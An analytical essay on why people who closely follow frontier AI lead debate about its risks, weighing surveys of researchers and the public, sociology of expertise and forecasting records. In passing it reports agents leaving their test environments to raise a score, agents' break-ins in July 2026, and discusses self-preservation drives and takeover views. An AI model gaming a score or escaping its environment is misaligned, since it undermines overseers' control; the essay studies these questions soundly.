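The first part of Karpathy's explanation is close to Mollick's. Many people tried free ChatGPT in the previous year and based their opinion on it. They laughed at its invented facts, and at videos in which its voice mode botched questions such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash. Karpathy accepted that these failures were real, but he thought they revealed little about the newest agents, such as Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

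He then argued that paying $200 a month for the best model would not be enough to close the gap. Recent gains were "peaky", with the largest in programming, mathematics and research. One reason is how models are trained. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. This works well when a computer can do the scoring, for example by running a program's tests, but there is no such test for a good wedding speech. The other reason is that businesses pay well for technical work, so AI companies put more staff on improving it than on improving everyday advice.

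Two people can pay for the same model and form very different impressions of it. One asks for help with a speech and finds the result slightly better than last year's. The other lets the model control a computer and watches it spend an hour reorganising a large body of code, or find security flaws that an attacker could use. Karpathy said that people who both paid for the best agents and used them professionally in technical fields were the most prone to "AI psychosis", his half-joking term for their state of mind. They worried more about how fast the models were improving and the consequences for cybersecurity. The two groups were "speaking past each other", though each was right about the product it had used.

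Data on what people ask chatbots support part of Karpathy's argument, which he based on his own social media feed. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a sample of conversations on consumer accounts and found that nearly 80% were about practical guidance, information or writing. Programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages, according to the United Nations University's summary of the study, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. The study also found that work messages grew steadily but other messages grew faster, so the share unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% by mid-2025. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the work share kept falling until the end of that year.

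These numbers probably understate how much technical work people do with AI, because programmers have moved to other tools. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes coding tasks moving from the company's ordinary chatbot to more automated systems. The 4.2% figure is also a share of messages rather than people, and the same person may ask for a recipe one day and a spreadsheet formula the next. The data do support the claim that a typical ChatGPT conversation is a poor place to notice the fastest progress.

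If Karpathy is right, other professions should start to pay attention as the tools get good at their work. There are early signs of this in how people use the tools. OpenAI reported in June that about 20% of Codex users were knowledge workers rather than developers, which would be roughly a million people, and that their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers. They mostly made things like reports, spreadsheets and contracts. OpenAI did not measure whether they also started to argue about AI risk.

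### Are heavy users simply well served?

The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that ChatGPT has not transformed life for someone who opens it only once or twice a week and has no use for it on most days. He suspects that talk of a "capability gap" lets OpenAI avoid admitting that it has no clear "product-market fit", meaning a product that meets a strong demand. On this view, programmers are enthusiastic because the tools suit their work, and other people's lack of enthusiasm does not mean that they have failed to understand the tools.

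Anthropic's data on its own users fit both explanations. Its March report found that more experienced users attempted higher-value tasks and were more likely to succeed. According to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*, these people had used Claude for at least six months, and they still did better after Anthropic controlled for the type of task, the model and the country. They may have learned to use it well, but people who found Claude useless had probably given up before six months, and comparing similar tasks does not correct for their absence. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that experienced users also used Claude for professional purposes more often, by 7 percentage points. They may have learned what it was good for, or people whose jobs suited it may have been the ones who stayed.

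Karpathy and Evans would disagree about a florist who was given a coding agent and a week of lessons. Karpathy's argument suggests that she would be astonished once she gave it a hard technical job. Evans might reply that she has no such job, and he would probably be right about most florists.

But a technology can be dangerous to people who have no use for it. A model that finds flaws in banking software matters to everyone with a bank account, including people who never write code. Evans has a good answer to the claim that casual users are missing a wonderful product, but his answer to the claim that they are missing a risk is therefore much weaker.

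### The time it takes to keep up

Following frontier AI takes time, even for someone with free access to every model. Axios writes that frontier users have "hundreds of hours of trial-and-error" behind them, with systems that change every few weeks. Amar Ujala counted twelve major models from four American companies in six weeks. Many of those were minor, but a reader has to look at each release to find that out. Karpathy said on a podcast that he spent 16 hours a day giving commands to groups of agents, which hardly anyone else could do or would want to do.

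What people learn about AI also goes out of date. Karpathy's example of the bumbling voice mode was fair in April. On 9 September, according to OpenAI's release notes (*ChatGPT kiadási megjegyzések*, 2026), ChatGPT's voice feature became able to call on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for harder questions, depending on the user's plan. Someone who read Karpathy's post in the spring and nothing since would now have an outdated idea of voice mode, like the people he was criticising.

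The discussion can be hard to follow for people who haven't used the latest models. When Sol and Fable were new, developers spent a week comparing their temperaments, and one AI researcher likened Fable to a wise owl and Sol to a rottweiler. Such comparisons are fun for people who have used both models but meaningless to everyone else.

If time is the main obstacle, close followers should mostly be people who are paid to keep up or have plenty of free time, and outsiders should catch up whenever releases slow down. Axios gives no figures on how people spend their time, so this explanation rests mainly on common sense. It also explains discussion of model capabilities better than discussion of policy, since it takes far more hours to judge whether Sol is better than Fable at finding security flaws than to decide whether a government should test such models before release.

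### People who were already interested

The earliest members of the AI safety community worried about AI before frontier models existed. Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000, and Bostrom described his paperclip-making AI in 2003. Many researchers who read Yudkowsky's essays probably had strong expectations about AI long before they used a capable chatbot. This is good evidence of selection, in which people follow AI because of what they already believe about it. It is weaker evidence about people who joined after ChatGPT, since ChatGPT may have changed their minds.

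The discussion need not attract mainly worried people. Jasmine Sun told Qureshi that the AI researchers she met had several reasons for building advanced AI. Some were optimistic about what it would do for humanity, and some thought it was coming whatever they did. Others wanted to secure their own future in case AI created a "permanent underclass". A few preferred a future in which machines were in charge, though Sun did not think this view was common. These people disagree about whether powerful AI will be good, but they all expect it to matter enormously. Someone who expects AI to be only a slightly better search engine has less reason to move to San Francisco or spend an evening reading a system card.

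If selection is strong, most close followers should agree that AI will be very powerful, and should have thought so before they began to follow it, but they should be divided over whether it will turn out well. Exceptions include Narayanan and Kapoor, who study AI for a living and expect it to spread gradually.

In OpenAI's figures, Plus subscribers in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam used more reasoning on average than those in many richer countries. OpenAI points out that $20 a month is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so the people who pay it may be keener than their neighbours. A similar filter may shape the AI debate, because when following AI takes a lot of money or time, the people who do it will tend to be those who already cared.

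As AI becomes easier to follow, the people who discuss it should become more like the general public. ChatGPT's users have changed in a similar way, though the people who debate AI may not have. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT's early adopters were disproportionately male, but that the gap between men and women had narrowed dramatically by July 2025.

### Friends, jobs and San Francisco

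Once people are interested, others can draw them further in. The imagined student in Ahmed and colleagues' study moved from a campus group to web forums to a job at an AI company. Sun describes a similar process across a city, through parties, conferences and friendships among the few people who know how to build frontier models. She thinks that because such people are scarce, the local culture matters mainly because of what it encourages talented young people to work on.

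The same culture that draws some people into the safety community may put others off it. Sun says that "doomer" has become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, applied to anyone who wants to slow AI down. She fears the label steers impressionable young people away from safety work and towards making AI more capable. Technical safety research seems to suffer less, partly because respected scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about the risks.

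Living among people who agree can also hide what everyone else thinks. Sun knows many AI researchers in San Francisco who are excited about a universal basic income and endless leisure. She says the idea is very unpopular with the American public, because most people want to work, and that the researchers don't realise this. Most outsiders don't know anyone at an AI company or in AI policy, so they have nobody to invite them into the conversation or pass on their objections.

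This evidence all comes from one journalist, and some of the people she interviewed are her friends. It makes recruitment a plausible explanation but doesn't show how much of the concentration recruitment accounts for. One way to find out would be to compare programmers who use the same AI agent equally often. If recruitment matters most, those with friends in the field should discuss AI risk far more than those without. If the tools themselves prompt discussion, a programmer in Leeds should discuss it about as much as one in San Francisco.

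### People who understand AI and reject it

Axios divides the public into three groups. "Doubters" still think of AI as faulty chatbots and viral mistakes. "Power users" run agents around the clock. "Resisters" understand AI, think they know where it is going, and want no part of it.

More exposure to AI may not settle the argument, because people who resist it can also follow it closely. Some have used it a great deal, and others may read about each advance but refuse to use it. Axios reports that a growing number of workers with technical skills fear that AI will make them obsolete, and quotes a Meta engineer who wrote "I'm done with tech". Better models may make such people like AI less.

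Axios does not count the people in any of its camps, and some of its examples of resistance are poor ones. It cites gunfire at the home of an Indianapolis legislator, accompanied by a note against data centres, and a firebomb thrown at Sam Altman's house. These were serious crimes, but we cannot infer from them how well the attackers understood AI, and they are a bad guide to people who object peacefully.

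Dividing people into three camps also conflates what they know about AI with how they feel about it. It leaves out people who admire AI without knowing much about it, and power users who are frightened by it. Many of the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" may be worried power users. It would be better to consider separately how closely people follow AI, how much they use it, and whether they want its development to continue.

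### Does seeing the systems cause worry?

Suppose a poll found that 60% of people who use coding agents every week were very worried about AI, compared with 40% of everyone else. Using the agents might have made people worried, or people who were already worried might have tried the agents to see what they could do. A job in software might also have given people both access to the agents and a reason to fear for their wages, in which case neither the use nor the worry caused the other.

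Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by recruiting 2,000 people who do not use agents and giving a randomly chosen half a year's subscription and some training. If 58% of that half were very worried at the end, compared with 40% of the others, then seeing the systems could account for nearly all of the gap in the poll, but if the figures were 41% and 40%, it could account for hardly any. Following Karpathy's argument, people with no technical work to do might never see what the agents are best at, so the researchers would have to analyze programmers and people in non-technical jobs separately.

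Surveying the same people every few months would be cheaper and could show whether they became worried about AI before or after they began following it closely. Companies also create rough experiments when they release a product in some countries before others. OpenAI introduced its "dots", agents that act without waiting for a prompt, in September 2026. Subscribers to its expensive Pro plan in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area could not use them until December, while Pro subscribers elsewhere could. Surveying both groups in August and again in November might have shown whether access to the agents changed people's views, though differences in the news between countries could also have affected the results.

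People can clearly worry about AI without following the models closely. Axios cites a Pew Research survey in which 63% of Americans said that AI was advancing too quickly, and few of them can have used a frontier agent. Sun also says that between her visits to Washington in February and March 2026, policymakers went from dismissing AI models as "stochastic parrots", which merely recombine words, to scrambling for ideas because their constituents were worried. But she also thinks that Mythos alerted the government to AI's risks to society, so a powerful model can get politicians' attention too.

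Uneven progress and selection seem the best-supported reasons why close followers lead the detailed discussion. Uneven progress fits what people ask chatbots to do, and selection fits the history of the safety community. Restricted access matters most for the strongest models, so cheaper subscriptions alone would probably bring few new people into the discussion. Many users already ignore the better models they have. Workplaces may bring in more people. OpenAI has switched dots on by default for companies that use ChatGPT Enterprise, so some employees will meet an agent without seeking one out.

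## Does closeness to the technology make people better judges of its risks?

People who follow frontier AI closely usually know more than others about what it can do. They can still be poor judges of the harm it might cause, though it is natural to trust them more about that too. Sociologists of science have studied a related question for decades, and have noticed that people's confidence in a technology changes with their distance from it, not always in the direction one would expect.

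### The certainty trough

In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) argues that the people most certain about a technology are one step away from it, relying on knowledge about it without producing it. The people who produce that knowledge are fairly uncertain. Those furthest away, who are hostile to the technology or committed to a rival, are the least certain of all. If we plot uncertainty against distance, the line starts high, dips into the trough of the title and rises again. MacKenzie therefore considers it an oversimplification to expect that the people closest to a technology trust it most and that people who know nothing about it fear it.

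MacKenzie's best-known example is the accuracy of American nuclear missiles. According to *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a blog post from an academic reading group, nobody had ever tested the missiles rigorously, so their accuracy was open to argument. Barry Goldwater, who wanted more spending on bombers, made it an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign. The post objects that the horizontal axis of MacKenzie's graph mixes distance from the technology with political and institutional loyalty. It argues that Goldwater's doubts owed as much to his politics as to his distance from the engineering, and that an air force officer's opinion of missiles might depend on which branch he served in.

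The objection also applies to AI. The Meta engineer who publicly said he was "done with tech" is hostile to AI despite being close to it, while a minister who has never used a chatbot may be enthusiastic about it. Politics and livelihood probably explain their attitudes better than distance from the technology does.

The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found other problems when she observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they work with. Several groups contribute to a climate model, so it is hard to separate those who produce knowledge from those who only use it. The modellers were also sometimes worse than some users at spotting the shortcomings of their own models. A maker can be less certain than a salesman and still miss a fault that an outsider finds. SecureBio, for example, found such a fault when it tested OpenAI's safeguards. The trough therefore doesn't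 prove that makers are the best judges, though people often cite it as if it did.

### "Distance lends enchantment"

In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, the British sociologist says that in science, as in love, "distance lends enchantment", meaning that results look more decisive to people further from the work. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) explains how this happens. The scientists whose experiments or theories bear directly on a dispute, called the "core-set", may number only a dozen. Their rivals keep giving them counter-arguments, so they are slow to become certain.

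Other scientists hear about the dispute from colleagues, journals and the media, all of which have to simplify it. They and other consumers of the research also have less use for small doubts, because they usually have to choose between two actions. A funder either pays for research on cold fusion or doesn't, and once the funder has decided, the remaining doubts become harder to maintain. Collins and Evans therefore expect scientists just outside the core-set to be the most certain in the short run. The public eventually sees only the settled result.

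This arrangement fails when the public sees a dispute before the core-set has settled it. People expect scientists to agree, as they appear to in textbooks, and instead find them contradicting one another and changing their minds. Anyone who began reading about AI risk in 2023 was in roughly this position.

A developer may claim that a new model's safeguards will stop it from helping to make a weapon. Both theories predict that the engineers who built the safeguards will be less sure of this than a customer who read about them in a system card. Both also predict that some people who follow AI closely but don't build models will be overconfident, because they too depend on system cards, benchmark scores and each other's summaries. The theories differ about outsiders. MacKenzie expects those who dislike AI to doubt what its makers say, whereas Collins and Evans mainly describe an audience that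 accepts a simplified result.

Neither theory predicts which way people will be wrong. Someone far from the technology could be too sure that AI is safe or too sure that it will kill everyone. Uncertainty doesn't make a person right either. The reading group's post suggests that, after 1960, there was reasonable confidence that the missiles could do their job. If that confidence was justified, the generals who relied on the missiles were right, and the hesitant engineers were only being careful.

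Collins and Evans also argue that scientists have no special authority on public questions outside their own specialism, and that people without degrees can be experts if they have the right experience. A self-taught tester who spends months trying to break a model may therefore know more about its weaknesses than a professor who works on medical images. But AI risk involves several specialisms, and someone who knows how OpenAI trained a model has no special insight into how a terrorist would obtain a virus, how a bank would respond to a cyberattack, or whether a government would shut down a profitable system in time.

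There is some evidence of uncertainty among people close to the technology. The 17 safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* in 2023 and early 2024 disagreed even about what the first human-level AI would look like. Seven expected something close to the language models of the time, perhaps with better training and tools, and four expected something quite different. Seven accepted some version of the view that a misaligned AI will take over, while two rejected it outright. But the interviewer chose people partly for the diversity of their opinions, so some of this disagreement comes from the selection. He also interviewed only people who took existential risk at least somewhat seriously.

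### What AI researchers worry about

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports what may be the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted by a team at University College London. The team emailed 99,516 people who had written recent papers on AI and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. Of the respondents, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or equalled its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics, the corresponding figures were 57% and 28%.

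When O'Donovan and colleagues asked the researchers to pick likely harms from a list, the researchers' top three were the same as the British public's: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The two groups differed much more about the benefits. Fewer than 1% of researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

The most quoted result comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the 3,718 people who answered mentioned existential risk. Malicious use came up in 10.6% of answers, other misuse in 9.9%, misinformation in 8.8% and job losses in 7.1%. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the AI safety community's focus on long-term and speculative dangers. They conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

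The result is good evidence that extinction was not most researchers' main worry in the summer of 2024, but much weaker evidence of how likely they thought it was. A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI will end in disaster but name fake news as the greatest worry, because fake news is happening now and seems easier to address.

The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They used 51 categories and could put each answer in up to three. "Alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate from "existential risk". The five categories total 12%, which is a maximum because an answer could be counted in more than one. Some of these answers were also vague. One answer under "advanced AI" was, in full, "I think the most interesting one is AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term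 for AI with broadly human abilities.

A fair comparison combines related categories on both sides. O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. So even on the most generous count of concerns about advanced AI and its control, researchers were about twice as likely to worry about what people would do with AI. This comparison supports the team's broader conclusion better than the 3% figure does.

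O'Donovan and colleagues also say that their results support "distance lends enchantment", with more uncertainty among the researchers closest to the technology. The evidence for this is thin, because the survey did not measure closeness to frontier models. It asked how far people's jobs involved AI, and three-quarters answered "mostly", but someone who trains small image classifiers could give the same answer. More than three-quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Many of them were probably outside what Collins and Evans call the core-set, in the wider scientific community, where the theory predicts that people will be most certain.

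The team found a wide range of worries, which is different from uncertainty. If half of a group is certain that AI will destroy jobs and the other half is certain that it won't, opinions are diverse but nobody is unsure. On one question, the researchers even seemed less uncertain than the public. When asked whether companies should need permission to train models on people's text and images, 25% of the British public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. But that question was about policy rather than what the technology can do, so it is weak evidence too.

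Comparing researchers in companies with those elsewhere is a slightly closer test. Company researchers were more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%), which fits the trough if they know how far the products fall short of the advertising. But they were also more likely to say that the public worries too much about the risks. Similar shares in every sector thought computer scientists were best placed to understand those risks, a view that Collins and Evans would dispute.

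Researchers' main worries depended more on their expectations about the future than on their type of employer. About half agreed that AGI was inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of the rest. Hype was the main worry for 2% of those who thought AGI was inevitable and 10% of the rest. Researchers with the same training and similar jobs can therefore have nearly opposite worries, depending on whether they think the technology will work.

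In an earlier survey, which O'Donovan's team summarises, Luye Bao and two colleagues asked 2,352 AI scientists about risks and benefits separately. They classed 41% of the scientists as ambivalent, meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Under 10% of the scientists were sceptical, compared with 25% of the public. The experts in this survey thus tended to expect AI to have large effects of both kinds, which may be a more useful description of them than "optimistic".

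### Experts compared with the American public

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compares 1,013 experts with 5,410 American adults, surveyed between August and October 2024. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 conferences, some about policy, ethics or social science, so they included people who study AI's effects as well as people who build it. Pew could weight its public sample to match the population, but it could not do the same for the experts because no reliable count of AI experts exists. The 56% therefore describes only the experts who replied.

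Among both men and women, AI experts were about three times as likely as the public to expect a positive effect from AI. Pew found that 63% of male experts expected one, compared with 22% of men in the general public. Among women, the figures were 36% and 12%. The gap between experts and the public therefore can't be mainly due to most experts being men, who are more positive about AI. Working on AI is associated with optimism, but male and female experts still differed sharply.

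The optimism could come from knowledge, from self-interest, or from selection, since few people spend years on a technology they expect to do harm. Three-quarters of the experts thought AI would benefit them personally, which was reasonable in a booming field, compared with a quarter of the public. Self-interest also seems to affect whom the experts trust. Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies.

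Experts were as worried as the public about some effects of AI, or more so. Of the experts, 62% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public, presumably because experts had more confidence in self-driving lorries. Similar shares of both groups were very concerned about inaccurate information and bias. On regulation, 56% of experts and about six in ten members of the public worried more that the government would do too little than that it would do too much. People can be hopeful about AI and still want stricter rules, so a poll that asks only about optimism is a poor guide to what experts want from policy.

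### Asking for the probability of disaster

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at major AI conferences or in journals. One question asked them to estimate how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%.

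O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the wording undermines the results because it treats AI researchers as having privileged access to the future and gives them no way to describe the risk in other terms. A single percentage also hides how unsure the researchers are. They add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, which may have influenced its choice of questions. They direct readers to a 2024 FAQ on the AI Impacts survey's methods by Katja Grace, who led the survey, as an interesting response on the choices made in both surveys.

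The criticism is right about privileged access, since publishing a paper on machine translation does not teach anyone to estimate the chance of human extinction. But we still have to ask about likelihood if we want to find people who think a disaster is unlikely but possible, because an open question about worries will mostly miss them. The answers also range from 0% to 99%, which shows a good deal of diversity. Another weakness of the question is that it combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, so two people who both answer 10% may have very different futures in mind.

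The two surveys are hard to reconcile completely. If the answers of 100 researchers matched both results, 40 would put the chance of catastrophe above 10%, but only three, or twelve on the most generous count, would name existential risk as their main worry. At least 28 would therefore see a better than one-in-ten chance of something like the end of humanity and worry more about something else. Some might reasonably think that the danger is remote or that they can do nothing about it. Others had probably never thought about the number before filling in a questionnaire. The AI Impacts figures are good evidence that many researchers would not dismiss the danger, but weak evidence of how large it is.

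### Does unfamiliarity explain scepticism?

Prominent researchers disagree widely about the size of the risk. Field contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. To find out why experts differ, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. He asked how well they knew certain ideas and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

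Field found two clusters of opinion among experts. Some saw AI as a tool that people could control, and tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the safety community's ideas, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

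One of these ideas is instrumental convergence, which holds that an AI with almost any goal would find certain subgoals useful, such as staying switched on, because it could not achieve much after someone turned it off. In the paper's detailed results, 63% of the experts had never heard of the idea or had heard only its name, and 37% knew at least a little about it. The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or very well. Among academics, 70% had never heard of it or had heard only its name.

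Few safety researchers took part. Field reports that they made up 9% of respondents, which would be about ten people if the percentage is of all 111. The number may be smaller, because only 87 people reached the final third of the survey. The safety researchers' average scores on the nine statements are all consistent with a group of seven. Most of these seven came from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study.

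The link between familiarity and concern was modest. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The difference was more striking for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of those who knew this idea well agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

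But 15% of that group is about four people out of 26. The seven safety researchers probably all knew the idea, because it is part of their job, and their average score was too low for any of them to have agreed with the statement. Without them, the comparison is four out of 19, or 21%, against 41%. A gap remains, but one changed answer would move the 21% by five points.

Even a large gap would not show that learning the ideas makes people worry, because familiarity would be partly an effect of agreement. Someone who finds the danger from AI plausible is likely to visit the safety community's forums and pick up its vocabulary there, while someone who finds it silly will stop reading after the first article. Similarly, people who can explain what it means for Mercury to be in retrograde probably believe in astrology more often than people who can't, but we would not conclude that astronomers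 are sceptical of astrology because they know too little about it.

The analogy with astrology is unkind to safety researchers, who have arguments and experiments to offer. Field found that the most concerned experts knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, such as the statistical models it uses. A sceptic could therefore reverse Field's reasoning and argue, with the same kind of evidence, that these experts are concerned because they don't know how AI works.

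Two of Field's other results count against his explanation. Most respondents hardly knew the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, so people can apparently have the idea without knowing the term. Field also had respondents read one of four randomly assigned passages and then rate the nine statements again. Three passages warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention extinction. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have reduced it. Concern rose slightly, but Field found no significant effect from the readings. The experiment could easily have missed a real change, because only about 22 people read each passage and they read for only a few minutes.

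Many respondents held views that fit neither camp. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought those risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a person can think that newspapers exaggerate a danger and still want engineers to work on it.

### Forecasts and outcomes

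Forecasts are a fairer test of judgement than opinions, because they can be checked against events. The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from AI experts and from superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at predicting world events. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) found that experts had underestimated how fast their own field would progress.

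Some people who follow AI closely made the opposite mistake and expected progress to be faster than it was. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster, published the scenario *AI 2027* with several colleagues. It describes AI systems that take over AI research and then quickly surpass people. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's first year with actual events and found that it had been too fast. Forecasters can be lenient when they grade themselves, so this unfavourable result is easier to believe than a favourable one would have been.

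These reports do not show whether the experts or the close followers were more accurate, because they cover different predictions. Suppose the experts expected an AI to pass some test in 2030 and the scenario's writers expected it in 2026. If it happened in 2027, the scenario's writers would have been too early but still much closer than the experts. If it happened in 2029, the experts would have been closer. A proper comparison needs both groups to answer the same questions in advance.

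The longest-range forecasts can't be checked yet. *Big Picture AI Safety* compares several median forecasts, made around 2023, of when human-level AI will arrive. The median was 2047 in the AI Impacts survey, but 2031 and 2032 on the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold. The sites used somewhat different definitions, which might explain part of the roughly 15-year gap. O'Donovan and colleagues summarize another survey, in which 76% of 475 members of the main American association for AI research thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. If scaling does produce AGI, most of the researchers surveyed will have been wrong about their own field.

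Forecasts could also test the certainty trough directly, if researchers used them to measure overconfidence. A forecaster who gives each of 20 events a 90% chance should see about 18 happen. If only 12 do, the forecaster was overconfident, whether the predictions were too early or too late. Researchers could put the same questions to engineers who train frontier models, close followers who only use them, and AI scientists who work on other things. If MacKenzie is right, the engineers should show the least overconfidence.

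### From capability to danger

A good record of forecasting AI capabilities is a reason to trust someone's forecast of what AI will be able to do next year, but a much weaker reason to trust their estimate of how dangerous it is, because the danger also depends on what happens once AI has those capabilities. Suppose Ana and Boris have equally good records, and both see an 80% chance that AI will be able to do most research by 2030. Ana thinks such a system would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, which puts the overall risk from this route at 0.8%. Boris thinks the chance would be 30%, which puts it at 24%. Their records on capability don't help us choose between these estimates, which differ by a factor of 30.

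Waiting to see whose forecast is right doesn't help much either. Suppose Ana puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% a year and Boris at 5%. The chance of getting through ten years safely is about 90% if Ana is right and 60% if Boris is. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore favor Ana by a factor of only 1.5, and someone who began by thinking them equally credible should still give Boris a 40% chance of being right. If the catastrophe were extinction, nobody would be left to count it against Ana's forecast.

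Past forecasts are more relevant when a person's view of the danger depends on timing. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI was "too far away to be worth worrying about". That is a weaker reason not to worry if experts keep underestimating the speed of progress, as the Forecasting Research Institute found. But such errors are not evidence that people will be unable to switch off an advanced system, or that it will have goals of its own.

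It would be more useful to collect forecasts about smaller failures, such as whether a model's safeguards will last a month after release or whether an agent will leave its test environment to get a better score. Anyone who predicted before July 2026 that an agent would do the latter deserves some credit for being right about how AI systems behave when people give them a score to maximise. That behaviour is more relevant to the dispute over losing control than any benchmark result is. But OpenAI could still stop the agents that did this, and it is easier to predict that a system will misbehave than that nobody will be able to stop it.

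## How do people outside the field form their views?

Most people have never tested a frontier model or made a forecast about one. They form their opinions about AI from the chatbots they use, the films they have seen, their jobs, the news and the people they trust. In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 American adults to name, in their own words, the first type of AI that came to mind. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbots were by far the most common answer, at about three in ten, followed by robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%), and generative AI or language models (6%).

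The complete results from Pew Research Center (2026) also show that jobs came to mind first for only 1% of people, scams for another 1%, and AI agents for less than 0.5%. People who follow AI closely talk about agents constantly, and the agents' break-ins of July 2026 may have changed that last figure. These answers don't show what people worry about most, since someone can think of ChatGPT first and still be most afraid of losing her job. But when a pollster asks whether "AI" is advancing too quickly, many people are probably picturing a chatbot, while the safety researchers who quote the result are picturing something else.

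### What people learn from chatbots

In the same survey, 49% of adults said they used chatbots. Among the rest, 60% cited lack of interest as a major reason, and only 29% cited not knowing how. About half of American adults therefore formed their views of AI without using a chatbot, though they may have used AI in other ways. Sixty per cent of all adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so at least 11% read these summaries but say they don't use chatbots.

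People who use chatbots get some direct experience of AI, though usually on easy tasks. Among the users Pew surveyed, 61% said chatbots helped their productivity and 9% said chatbots hurt it. They were less positive about the effect on their relationships with other people, where 13% saw help, 15% saw harm and the rest saw neither.

Small successes may lead people to trust AI with larger tasks. YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans how much they would let an AI agent spend on their behalf without approval, and 56% would not let one shop for them at all. Among people who had used AI to find recipes, 34% refused. Good results with recipes may have made them more trusting, or they may have trusted AI more to begin with.

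People seem to keep using chatbots even after getting wrong answers. For CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, researchers interviewed people in the United States and India who used chatbots every week and kept up with the news. Well over half had received wrong information at least once, but they corrected the chatbot and kept using it. They were not as patient with newspapers and television. However, CNTI recruited only people who still used chatbots weekly, so the study excluded anyone who had given up on them after a bad answer.

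People's views on how AI will affect society don't depend only on their own experience with it. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI*, even British adults who reported good experiences with AI remained concerned about its wider effects. These attitudes are compatible. For example, a father may be glad that a chatbot helps him write letters and still not want it to write his daughter's essays.

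### What people think happens inside a chatbot

People also reason about AI from their idea of how it works. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what a chatbot does when it answers a question, and published the full data. Mishra (2026), an education professor, reanalysed the data in *How do people think AI works?* and reports that 45% thought the chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each reply. Only 28% chose the answer counted as correct in the survey, that the system guesses what words should come next from patterns it has learned.

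Using chatbots apparently doesn't teach people how chatbots work. Regular users chose the correct answer 27% of the time and the database answer 44% of the time, almost the same rates as everyone else. Their mistake is understandable, because a chatbot answers questions much as a search engine does and often adds links. One of CNTI's Indian interviewees called chatbots "nothing but a library". The database answer is also partly right, because many chatbots now search the web before they reply, although the model still composes the text.

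The claim that people could lose control of AI would make little sense to Ruth, who thinks of AI as a database, because a database has no aims and does nothing between questions. If ChatGPT gives her a wrong date, she will suppose that someone entered it wrongly and can correct it. If it explains how to make a poison, she will think the company should delete that entry. She could still worry a great deal about AI, but her worries would be about who owns the database, what it contains about her, and whether its entries are biased.

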